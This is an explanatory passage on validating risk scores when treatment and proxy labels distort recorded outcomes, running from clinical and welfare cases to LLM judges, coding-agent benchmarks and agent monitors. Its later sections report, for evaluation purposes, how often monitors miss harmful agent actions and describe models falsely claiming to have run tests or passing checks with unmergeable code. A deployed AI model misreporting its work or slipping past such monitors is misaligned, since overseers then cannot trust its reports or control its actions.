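This matters for the second Epic model too. In the Boston study, doctors may already have suspected sepsis during much of the eight hours that the usual analysis covered, so the AUC of 0.86 from that analysis doesn't show how often the model would have warned them first.

### Asking what would have happened

When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, no later test can show whether treatment would have worked. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate such unknown outcomes using expert judgement. They studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest at one American medical centre.

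The researchers considered the recorded outcome usable for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of the other 1,429, and organ failure or another cardiac arrest prevented the remaining 562 from showing whether they could recover. The recovery rate is 29% if all 1,429 are counted as unable to recover and 68% if they are left out, but neither figure is the rate under continued treatment.

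The expert judgements came from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025). Three to five experts reviewed each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, and most of their estimates were 1% or lower.

Shen and colleagues tested models against the recorded outcomes where they were usable and against the experts' average estimates elsewhere. Three of the models show how little the AUC revealed about the difference:

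| Training method | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Known outcomes and experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Strong alignment with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The model trained only on known outcomes gave uncertain patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The strongly aligned model nearly matched the experts, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were very inaccurate. Giving each of those patients the average 68% chance of recovery would have produced a Brier score of 0.218, about half the model's 0.407 (lower is better). The model's training gave observed poor outcomes 32 times the weight of good ones, which pushed its predictions down for everyone.

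The experts' estimates are useful for showing how much the models' predictions differ for patients whom an ordinary test leaves out. But they can't establish which model is right, because the experts may share the treating doctors' pessimism, especially if they learned from hospitals where doctors routinely withdrew care from similar patients. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of expert belief, not as the true chance of recovery.

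### Ways to allow for the response

The most direct remedy is to predict the outcome under a specified treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for patients with slow-growing tumours. The centre could then treat only the patients with fast-growing tumours, and 100 of the 200 patients would survive six months, as many as if it had treated everyone.

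The centre couldn't learn this from its own records because it had always treated every patient. Many hospitals lack the data that van Amsterdam and colleagues say such models require, which is either large randomised trials with detailed patient information or observational records that include every important influence on both treatment and outcome.

Testers need to know what staff did and when, but that isn't enough, because a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can mislead. Suppose 100 patients have an average 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat the 60 sicker patients, whose untreated risk is 50%. Treatment halves their risk, so 15 of them deteriorate. The other 40 have a 25% risk, and 10 deteriorate. Both groups have a 25% rate of deterioration, so the treatment appears useless unless the records also explain why doctors chose those patients.

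A hospital can avoid that problem by hiding the score for a randomly chosen group of patients. In the original deterioration example, 40% of the patients with hidden scores would deteriorate, compared with 20% of the others, so the hospital could see that the score was accurate and that showing it helped. Doctors still act on their own suspicions when the score is hidden, so the 40% measures risk under usual care, not risk without treatment. Hiding the score becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that showing it saves lives.

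Kamran and colleagues cut off the data at the first clinical suspicion of sepsis. This method requires no experiment, and it keeps a doctor's orders in response to that suspicion from inflating the model's measured accuracy. But the tester has to infer suspicion from those orders, and a routine lactate test may not mean that anyone suspected sepsis. The cut-off also doesn't correct for treatment that changes the outcome. If early antibiotics stop a patient from ever meeting the sepsis criteria, an earlier warning still counts as false.

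### When the effect is small enough to ignore

An institution can estimate the size of the distortion before choosing a remedy:

change in the observed rate = share of cases where the score changed the treatment × average effect of that change on risk

If the score changes treatment for all 100 high-risk patients and the change lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, the observed rate falls from 40% to 20%. If it changes treatment for only 10 of them, the rate falls to 38%. With 100 patients, chance can easily move the rate by 10 points, so a 2-point effect makes little difference to the test. With 10,000 patients, chance would usually move the rate by less than 1 point, so the tester should correct for a 2-point effect.

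The distortion is zero if nobody sees the score or if the response can't affect the outcome. It is probably small when staff mostly ignore the score, as the caseworkers did in the jobseekers' pilot. An average across all patients can hide a large distortion among those just above a treatment threshold, so the tester should estimate the distortion separately for each risk band.

The 21% reduction in injury admissions in the Colorado child-welfare trial is large enough to matter when validating a score. If a model had correctly predicted those admissions under the old practice, its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio would have fallen from 1 to about 0.79 once the teams began using the score. Recalibrating the model to the new rate would make its predictions too low for any agency that didn't respond to the score in the same way.

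## Does the recorded outcome measure the harm that matters?

The Colorado agency wants to keep children safe, but hospital admissions for injury only partly measure safety. If a parent hurts a child and never takes her to a doctor, no admission appears in the data. Admissions are therefore a proxy outcome, as are arrests, insurance costs and diagnosis codes. A score can be perfectly calibrated to a proxy and still misestimate the risk of the harm itself.

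### A health score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital. They compared it with the later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

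The software didn't use race as an input, and its score was well calibrated for costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

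The developers had trained the score to predict total medical spending, which usually rises with illness. However, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work or child care, and distrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate Black patients' illness relative to White patients'. Researchers call this label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters.

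To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the proportion of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing what the score predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

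| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the first, which selected the fewest Black patients.

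The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one. How ill patients are also doesn't show who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would, but this can't be tested with data on costs or diagnoses.

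### The target and its proxy

In Guerdan and colleagues' framework for finding such problems, Y* is the target outcome, such as illness, which nobody observes directly, and Y is the recorded proxy, such as cost. The developer of a score first chooses a Y to represent Y* (measurement), then trains a model to predict Y (prediction). An AUC or a calibration plot tests only the prediction step.

One recommended way to examine the measurement is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of healthcare costs would still rank a very ill patient who can't get to a doctor below a healthier patient who can. A larger dataset or a better model wouldn't help, since the prediction is already perfect.

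The framework also includes the decision, which can affect both the target (Y*) and the proxy (Y). Enrolling a patient in a care programme may improve her health while raising her costs, so the proxy can worsen as the target improves. This problem is separate from that of decisions leaving some outcomes unobserved.

### One score, two groups

Unequal recording can make a score look calibrated in two groups when it is right in only one. Suppose the institution in the 1,000-case example had followed all 300 medium-band recommendations, so that no outcomes were missing and 45 patients came to harm. Of the 300 patients, 150 live near the hospital and return if something goes wrong. The other 150 live far away, and half of those harmed never return.

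| | Live near | Live far away | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Patients harmed | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Harms the hospital records | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| True rate | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The hospital would restate the band's risk as 10%, and separate checks of the two groups would both show perfect calibration, even though patients who live far away would actually face twice the stated risk.

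Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the general relationship:

recorded rate = (1 − false negative rate) × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the false negative rate is the share of harms missing from the record, and the false positive rate is the share of unharmed patients recorded as harmed. Among the distant patients, 20% are harmed, half of those harms are recorded, and no unharmed patients are recorded as harmed, so the recorded rate is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.10. The hospital could calculate the true rate from the recorded rate if it knew both error rates, but its outcome table doesn't contain them.

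The hospital could find missing harms by telephoning patients. Of the 135 distant patients with no recorded harm, 15 were actually harmed. If the hospital called 40 of these patients at random and they all answered accurately, it would expect to find four or five harms, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

A fairness check based on the same record would miss the problem. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026), a preprint that proposes a set of tests for clinical AI, distinguishes equal rates of flagging from need-based fairness, which requires predictions to track how ill patients are. If a hospital measures need by spending or visits, unequal access to care distorts the standard used to judge the predictions. Bellibatlu therefore would not use the result to decide whether a system is ready until the hospital has a measure of need that doesn't depend on how much care patients used. Blood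 test results come closer to such a measure than bills do, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

### When the decision changes the record

The errors in a proxy can also depend on how people respond to the score. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the care-management data and found that, among patients without high medical need, the cost proxy wrongly counted 64% of those enrolled in the programme as high-need, compared with 37% of those not enrolled. Among high-need patients, it missed 13% of those enrolled and 39% of those not enrolled. The researchers consider this consistent with closer supervision of enrolled patients, which generates more bills.

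Putting these rates into the equation shows how misleading costs could be. Suppose 30% of a group would have high medical need without the programme. Measured by cost, 44% would appear to have high need. If the programme reduced the true share to 20%, the share measured by cost would rise to 69%. A hospital that judged its score by costs would conclude that the score had identified the right patients but that the programme had not reduced their need.

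In their experiments, models were considerably less reliable when corrected only for measurement error or only for the effects of treatment. Their method corrects for both but, like reweighting, can fail if experts acted on unrecorded facts. In its basic form, it also assumes that, for a given decision, the proxy's error rates are the same for all patients. That assumption would not hold at the hospital with distant patients.

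### Arrests and where police look

Police can arrest people only for offences they discover, so arrests depend partly on where they look. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study of drug dealing in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study used movement data from mobile phones to measure speeding and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for how much people sped.

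Arrests depend partly on how heavily an area is policed, so a score that correctly predicts arrests in every neighbourhood may exaggerate how much more crime people in heavily policed areas commit. Missed court hearings are less affected by this problem because the court itself records who fails to appear. This is a good reason to test the two outcomes separately.

Developers often give a model every available fact, assuming that a useless one will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when the label is biased. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit an average of six offences over some period. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. If one man from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, the first man has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight.

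People's behaviour tends to move back towards the average. If each man moves halfway, the first will commit five offences in the next period and the second seven, and they can expect 2.5 and 1.75 arrests respectively. A model that uses the neighbourhood will predict these arrests correctly, and so will rank the first man as riskier even though he will commit fewer offences. A model that uses only past arrests will predict 2.125 arrests for both men, which is less accurate but doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

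The paper's theorem gives the change in squared error from adding a predictor, which in words is:

change in error = variance it adds to the predictions − 2 × covariance of the new predictions with the true outcome

The covariance and the added variance are both averages among people who are alike in the other predictors. Adding a predictor increases the error if the covariance is less than half the added variance. This includes any covariance that is zero or negative, because the added variance is positive whenever the predictions change. In the example, adding the neighbourhood raises the average squared error against offences from 16.0 to 16.9, while the error against expected arrests falls from 0.14 to zero. If the proxy differed from the truth only by random noise, the extra information would generally help.

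Nobody can observe all the offences people commit, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated them for 25,918 felony cases with real arrest records. Adding neighbourhood to the risk model worsened its ranking of people by risk if those from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest history, and improved it if they offended sufficiently more. A developer can't tell from the arrest data which is true, and so must rely on other evidence.

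Their second test used a synthetic version of the care-management data that included a measure of illness. One cost-prediction model had 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics. Another used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Removing predictors improved the selection even though both models still predicted costs.

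### Can experts repair a bad proxy?

Doctors might correct a score that predicts cost rather than illness, because they know the programme exists to help sick patients. The care-management study provides a way to test this, because doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment.

Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with an expected 3.4% under random choice and 6.4% under choice by predicted illness. So doctors corrected little of the bias. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other factors missing from the data, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement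 alone.

An expert's label can also be a proxy. Radiologists rate breast images on a standard scale, where category 3 means "probably benign" (a cancer risk of no more than about 2%) and category 4A means low suspicion (a risk between 2% and 10%). Humpherys and Jones point out that the category is a reader's judgement, not a biological fact. An AI trained to predict the category can agree well with radiologists and still give the wrong risk of cancer.

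Their hypothetical AI gives a scan a 70% chance of being category 3 and a 30% chance of being 4A. Suppose cancer is present in 1% of the scans radiologists place in category 3 and 6% of those they place in 4A. Among 1,000 scans with this AI result, there would be 7 cancers in the 700 category 3 scans and 18 in the 300 category 4A scans, an overall risk of 2.5%. The AI's most likely label, category 3 ("probably benign"), would be right for 700 scans, but the overall risk would exceed the maximum for that category.

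Comparing the AI's category with a radiologist's validates the label, but validating the risk requires counting cancers among the scans that the AI puts in each category. Follow-up can affect this count. Doctors usually take a biopsy in category 4 but often only monitor patients in category 3 ("probably benign"), so putting a cancer in category 3 may delay its appearance in the record.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that expert readings, instrument measurements and proxies such as cost can all be biased. It recommends that dataset creators document who chose the labels and how they produced them.

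### What agreement between imperfect measures proves

If every measure is imperfect, testers can check whether several agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the measures could share an error.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a harmful drug reaction, but staff record only 60 of the reactions in the charts. Billing clerks work from the charts and code 54 of the reactions. An expert panel reads the same charts and identifies 57, 51 of which the clerks also coded. The clerks and panel disagree about only nine patients, and their kappa is 0.91, but both miss the 40 reactions that nobody wrote down.

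Statistical methods can lead to the same mistake. Latent class analysis estimates a hidden truth from several measures, but Guerdan and colleagues note that it assumes the measures are independent once the truth is known. The clerks coded 51 of the panel's 57 reactions, so under that assumption they catch 89% of all reactions. Their 54 codes would then imply a total of about 60 reactions rather than 100.

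A source outside the charts would reveal the gap. Suppose a telephone survey finds 80 of the 100 reactions and misses the other 20 for reasons unrelated to what staff wrote down. If the clerks coded 43 of those 80, they caught about 54% of them. Dividing the clerks' 54 coded reactions by that share gives an estimated total of about 100. The survey is more useful than a second panel reading the same charts because its errors differ from the charts' errors.

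Obermeyer and colleagues' finding is persuasive because laboratory results and blood-pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's opinion, pointed in the same direction as the diagnoses. All three could still share one error, since none of them exist for patients who never visit a clinic.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a score trained on one proxy against several others. A child-welfare agency might use confirmed abuse, repeat referrals, foster placements and, as a more independent check, hospital admissions. Testers should also run these tests within each group. A single test on all patients could have missed the racial bias of the cost model in the care-management study, because the model did reasonably well overall at finding patients with chronic conditions.

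Where no trustworthy measure of the outcome exists, Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, offer software that estimates the true outcome and the errors in the record together. One version treats an algorithm's recommendation and a person's later decision to accept or override it as two imperfect measures of the same unobserved true outcome. It allows the decision to depend on the recommendation, which ordinary latent class analysis doesn't. They demonstrate this version on pretrial data from Prince William County, Virginia.

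The analyst must specify which facts affect the true outcome and which affect the errors. The equations fit equally well if "failure" and "non-failure" are swapped, so the software selects the version in which the record is more accurate. If the record were worse than chance, the software would select the wrong version. Hochstedler Webb and Wells caution that collecting more data can't easily overcome measurement error, so a small sample of directly measured outcomes may be more useful than another million records of the same kind.

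## Can scores for language models and AI agents be validated this way?

Outcomes are easy to measure directly when an AI answers a question that has an answer key. A tester can check at once whether a model solved an equation, and no expert's decision hides the result. But most requests to language models have no answer key. Nobody can look up, for example, whether a reply to a distressed user was safe. An agent (an AI system that takes actions such as editing files) may delete the wrong data without its user noticing for weeks.

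### Where the scores come from

Developers produce risk scores for AI output in several ways, and each goes with a different idea of failure.

| Score | How developers obtain it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a percentage beside its answer | The answer doesn't match the key |
| Token probability | Software reads the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or to "Yes" when asked if the answer is right | The answer doesn't match the key |
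| Agreement between repeated answers | The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share that match the most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |
| LLM judge | A language model grades the output against written criteria | Experts consider the output unacceptable |
| Monitor | A model reviews an agent's action and allows or blocks it | The action does damage or goes beyond what the user authorised |

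The calibration methods described earlier work without changes when there is an answer key. Xie and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B's calibration using questions with known answers, so their success doesn't show that confidence in open-ended advice can be corrected the same way.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes guesses, because a guessed date tends to change between attempts, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 60 of those errors are the same in all ten attempts. If 700 of its correct answers are equally consistent, the 760 answers with full agreement have an implied risk of zero, but 60 of them, or about 8%, are wrong.

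LLM judges can also rate the same response inconsistently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one in five differed from that judge's most common rating. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, describe judges' scores as almost arbitrary in the worst case. A developer can make the ratings more repeatable by turning off the randomness in the model's output, but they can still be wrong.

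Judges also give many responses the same rating, which limits how well they can rank responses. If a judge rates both responses equally in 60% of the pairs that contain one sound and one faulty response, and ranks 90% of the remaining pairs correctly, its AUC is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.66.

### Testing a judge against people

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate a language model used as a judge. Several people rate each item in a test set. The tester combines each item's ratings into a single "gold label", often by majority vote, and measures how often the model agrees with these labels.

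*Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The papers were chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

The paper also cites a study that compared several automatic graders with two human annotators. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. GPT-4o-mini, used as a single judge, reached 0.567 against the humans, and a panel of three language models reached 0.432. Software that searched for expected words reached 0.049, which is close to chance.

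Word matching always gives the same answer the same score, but that score can be wrong. A program that looks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. Checks on an agent's results can be just as misleading. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks.

*Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum agreement levels of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and risk scoring, and 0.80 for results that decide whether a system is deployed. The two higher levels are the paper's own, and no study has shown that a judge with agreement above 0.80 prevents more harm than one below it.

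The paper's own use of language models suggests that they are better suited to finding information stated in a text than to applying a standard. Three models and the author read the 55 papers and recorded which agreement statistic each one used. Their agreement was 0.834 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters. Alpha fell to 0.536 when they had to judge whether the statistic suited the study. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

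In the teaching-video study, the AI judge predicted the experts' blind consensus about as well as the median expert did, with an average error of 0.85 points against 0.87. Individual experts' average errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.00. These results don't establish whether students learn more from the videos the judge rates highly, which would require testing the students.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

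The judge can't be validated this way if the experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate eight aspects of each response.

The psychiatrists' intraclass correlations (ICCs) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. On one aspect, alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. They agreed most on responses about ADHD and least on responses about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

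If the disagreement were random error, classical test theory would limit the expected correlation between any judge's scores and one expert's ratings to the square root of that expert's reliability. With a reliability of 0.295, even a judge that is always right would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.54.

Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. The reliability of an average of k experts is:

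k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one. For three psychiatrists at 0.295, this gives 0.56 and a ceiling of 0.75. The formula works well when raters are measuring the same thing. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters graded chatbots' behaviour over 449 days of conversation. One rater's reliability was 0.82 and the average of all four reached 0.95, as the formula predicts.

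Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging their psychiatrists' ratings because the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Some differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews revealed three approaches to treatment. One puts the most weight on safety, another on keeping the user engaged, and the third on the user's culture. A reply that tells someone to call a crisis line immediately might earn a 5 under the first approach and a 2 under the second, and the average of 3.5 would represent neither view.

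*Measurement Without Validity* cites the same figures but concludes instead that nobody had defined a good response precisely enough to measure it. Some evidence supports this. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists graded the suicide risk expressed in 20 posts on a four-level scale. Any two of them disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. But 20 posts is a small sample, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts in the study.

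Grading the danger in a post is also easier than grading a reply to it. A closer comparison is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), in which clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users who might be suicidal. LLM judges agreed well with the clinicians' consensus (reliability coefficients were 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.2). A detailed rubric may therefore help, even on this subject.

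That agreement leaves out some serious disputes among the clinicians. They disagreed 229 times, and in 27.5% of those disagreements, the most common kind, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". A judge that matches the consensus in these cases still contradicts one of the experts about whether the reply is dangerous. An institution would learn more from the judge's agreement with each clinician than from its agreement with the consensus alone.

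Replacing the experts with several LLM judges doesn't solve the problem of low agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared judges' ratings of nine models, leaving out each judge's ratings of its own answers. On safety and relevance, the judges' absolute agreement was between 0.12 and 0.28, about as low as the psychiatrists'.

### When more than one rating is defensible

A rater who thinks two ratings are reasonable usually has to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues show that this forced choice can make a good judge look bad.

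Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think that only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think that only "no" is, and 60 would accept either. To be safe, 54 of the 60 choose "yes", so 74 people rate the comment as toxic. A judge model could reflect the same mix of views but usually choose "no" when either answer is acceptable. It would then answer "yes" only 26% of the time, and the standard test would rate it as badly wrong.

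Another judge might answer "yes" 74% of the time because it rates "yes" as the only reasonable answer that often. It would match the human ratings perfectly, even though 80 of the 100 people would have accepted "no".

Guerdan and colleagues express the ratings a tester sees as a product:

observed ratings = forced-choice effects × rater errors × ratings people find reasonable

The forced-choice term is a table of the probabilities that someone who accepts a particular set of ratings will choose each one. The error term allows for lapses of attention. In the example, nobody lapses, and the share of "yes" ratings is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74.

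The remedy is to ask people to mark every rating they consider reasonable, or to offer "maybe" as an option. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

Their model assumes that everyone resolves doubtful cases the same way, but the three psychiatrists probably would not. The institution also has to choose a cutoff, which is a policy decision. For example, it could withhold any reply that at least 30% of experts might reasonably call harmful, or raise the threshold to half, but neither cutoff measures how many users come to harm.

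### Software, where testers have both records

Programmers have both automated tests, which run code and check the result, and expert decisions. Someone who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it, or add it to the project. A maintainer who rejects code that passed its tests is in effect overriding the tests.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, has compared the two records twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, four of which had passed, and considered none ready to merge. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work on average, mostly because they lacked adequate tests or documentation.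 The study was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, and METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's submissions, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning they would accept its code half as often as they accepted the human-written changes.

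On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the submissions that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. It also depends on only 47 reviews, so the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example from 62% down to 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

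The choice of record greatly affects how capable a model appears. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. However, the model had only one attempt at each task, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

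Maintainers rejected some submissions because the code didn't work or broke something else, and others because it was wordy or ignored the project's style. A company that wants to predict software failures should count these two kinds of rejection separately, since a rejection is not always evidence of a fault.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of the same name "Flawed". METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything the tests rejected. It checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but it hadn't chosen those problems at random.

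Neither METR study tracked later defects. In the 2026 study, the merge decisions were hypothetical and the code went into private copies of the projects, so no users could run into its bugs. A tester with real merges could link each one to later bug reports, emergency fixes and reversals. These records would still cover only accepted code, but software offers a way around selective labels that medicine doesn't, because a tester can run a rejected change a year later against every test written since. This would reveal many of the failures that the maintainer prevented by rejecting the change, but not the extra work of maintaining badly written code.

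### What users' interruptions reveal

Once an agent is in use, its developer can record when people stop it. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of when people stopped Claude Code, its programming agent. All the figures are self-reported, calculated from Anthropic's own logs.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier, reports that people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, drawing on the same research, reports that new users let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. When Claude Code did ask, users approved 93% of requests.

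If a developer counted interruptions as failures, Claude Code would appear almost twice as risky with experienced users. Some of that difference could be real, because Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks. But beginners also tend to approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The same bad action might therefore be logged as a refused request for a beginner and as an interruption for an experienced user.

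The 93% approval rate is just as ambiguous. It would be reassuring if users read each request, but users who approve out of habit would produce the same rate.

To validate a risk grade, a developer needs the interruption rate for each grade. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that most of the agents' actions were low-risk, although some were in fields such as healthcare and finance. An overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how often users interrupt dangerous actions. For example, if users interrupt 5% of 9,900 low-risk turns and 40% of 100 high-risk turns, the overall rate is 5.4%. If users stopped supervising the high-risk turns, it would fall only to 5.0%.

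Even rates for each grade would need a correction for actions nobody was watching. If an agent acted without asking while its user was away, the user had little chance to interrupt it. Developers could ask users or independent reviewers to examine a random sample of these actions afterwards, just as a hospital could audit its overrides.

Anthropic also offers an "auto mode", in which a monitor decides whether to allow an action. The software developer Simon Willison considers this safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Even if 11% is the share of harmful actions that get through, the risk of harm also depends on how often agents attempt such actions.

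Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that misses 11% of the harmful actions would block 89 and allow 11. If it also blocked 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000, fewer than 1% of the actions it blocked would be harmful. Users who got used to overriding the blocks might let through some of the 89 as well.

### Predicting a failure rate before release

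To test predictive validity, a developer can randomly sample recent conversations before release and have the new model write the last reply in each. The developer grades these replies for a specific failure, such as claiming to have run a test that the model never ran. After release, the developer grades a sample of the model's real replies in the same way.

Suppose the developer finds 20 failures in 100,000 replies before release and 30 in 100,000 after it. The observed rate is 1.5 times the prediction, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With 200 and 300 failures in a million replies each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

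The two rates can match and still be wrong if the same LLM judge grades both samples. If the judge misses half of the failures in each sample, both rates will be half the true rate, so experts need to check some of the replies it passed. The developer also publishes both rates, so outsiders can verify the comparison only if they can draw their own sample.

The method works less well for agents. A developer can replay a conversation, but can't easily recreate the websites, files and colleagues an agent dealt with at the time. People may also give a better agent harder work, which would raise the failure rate even if the prediction was right for the old tasks.

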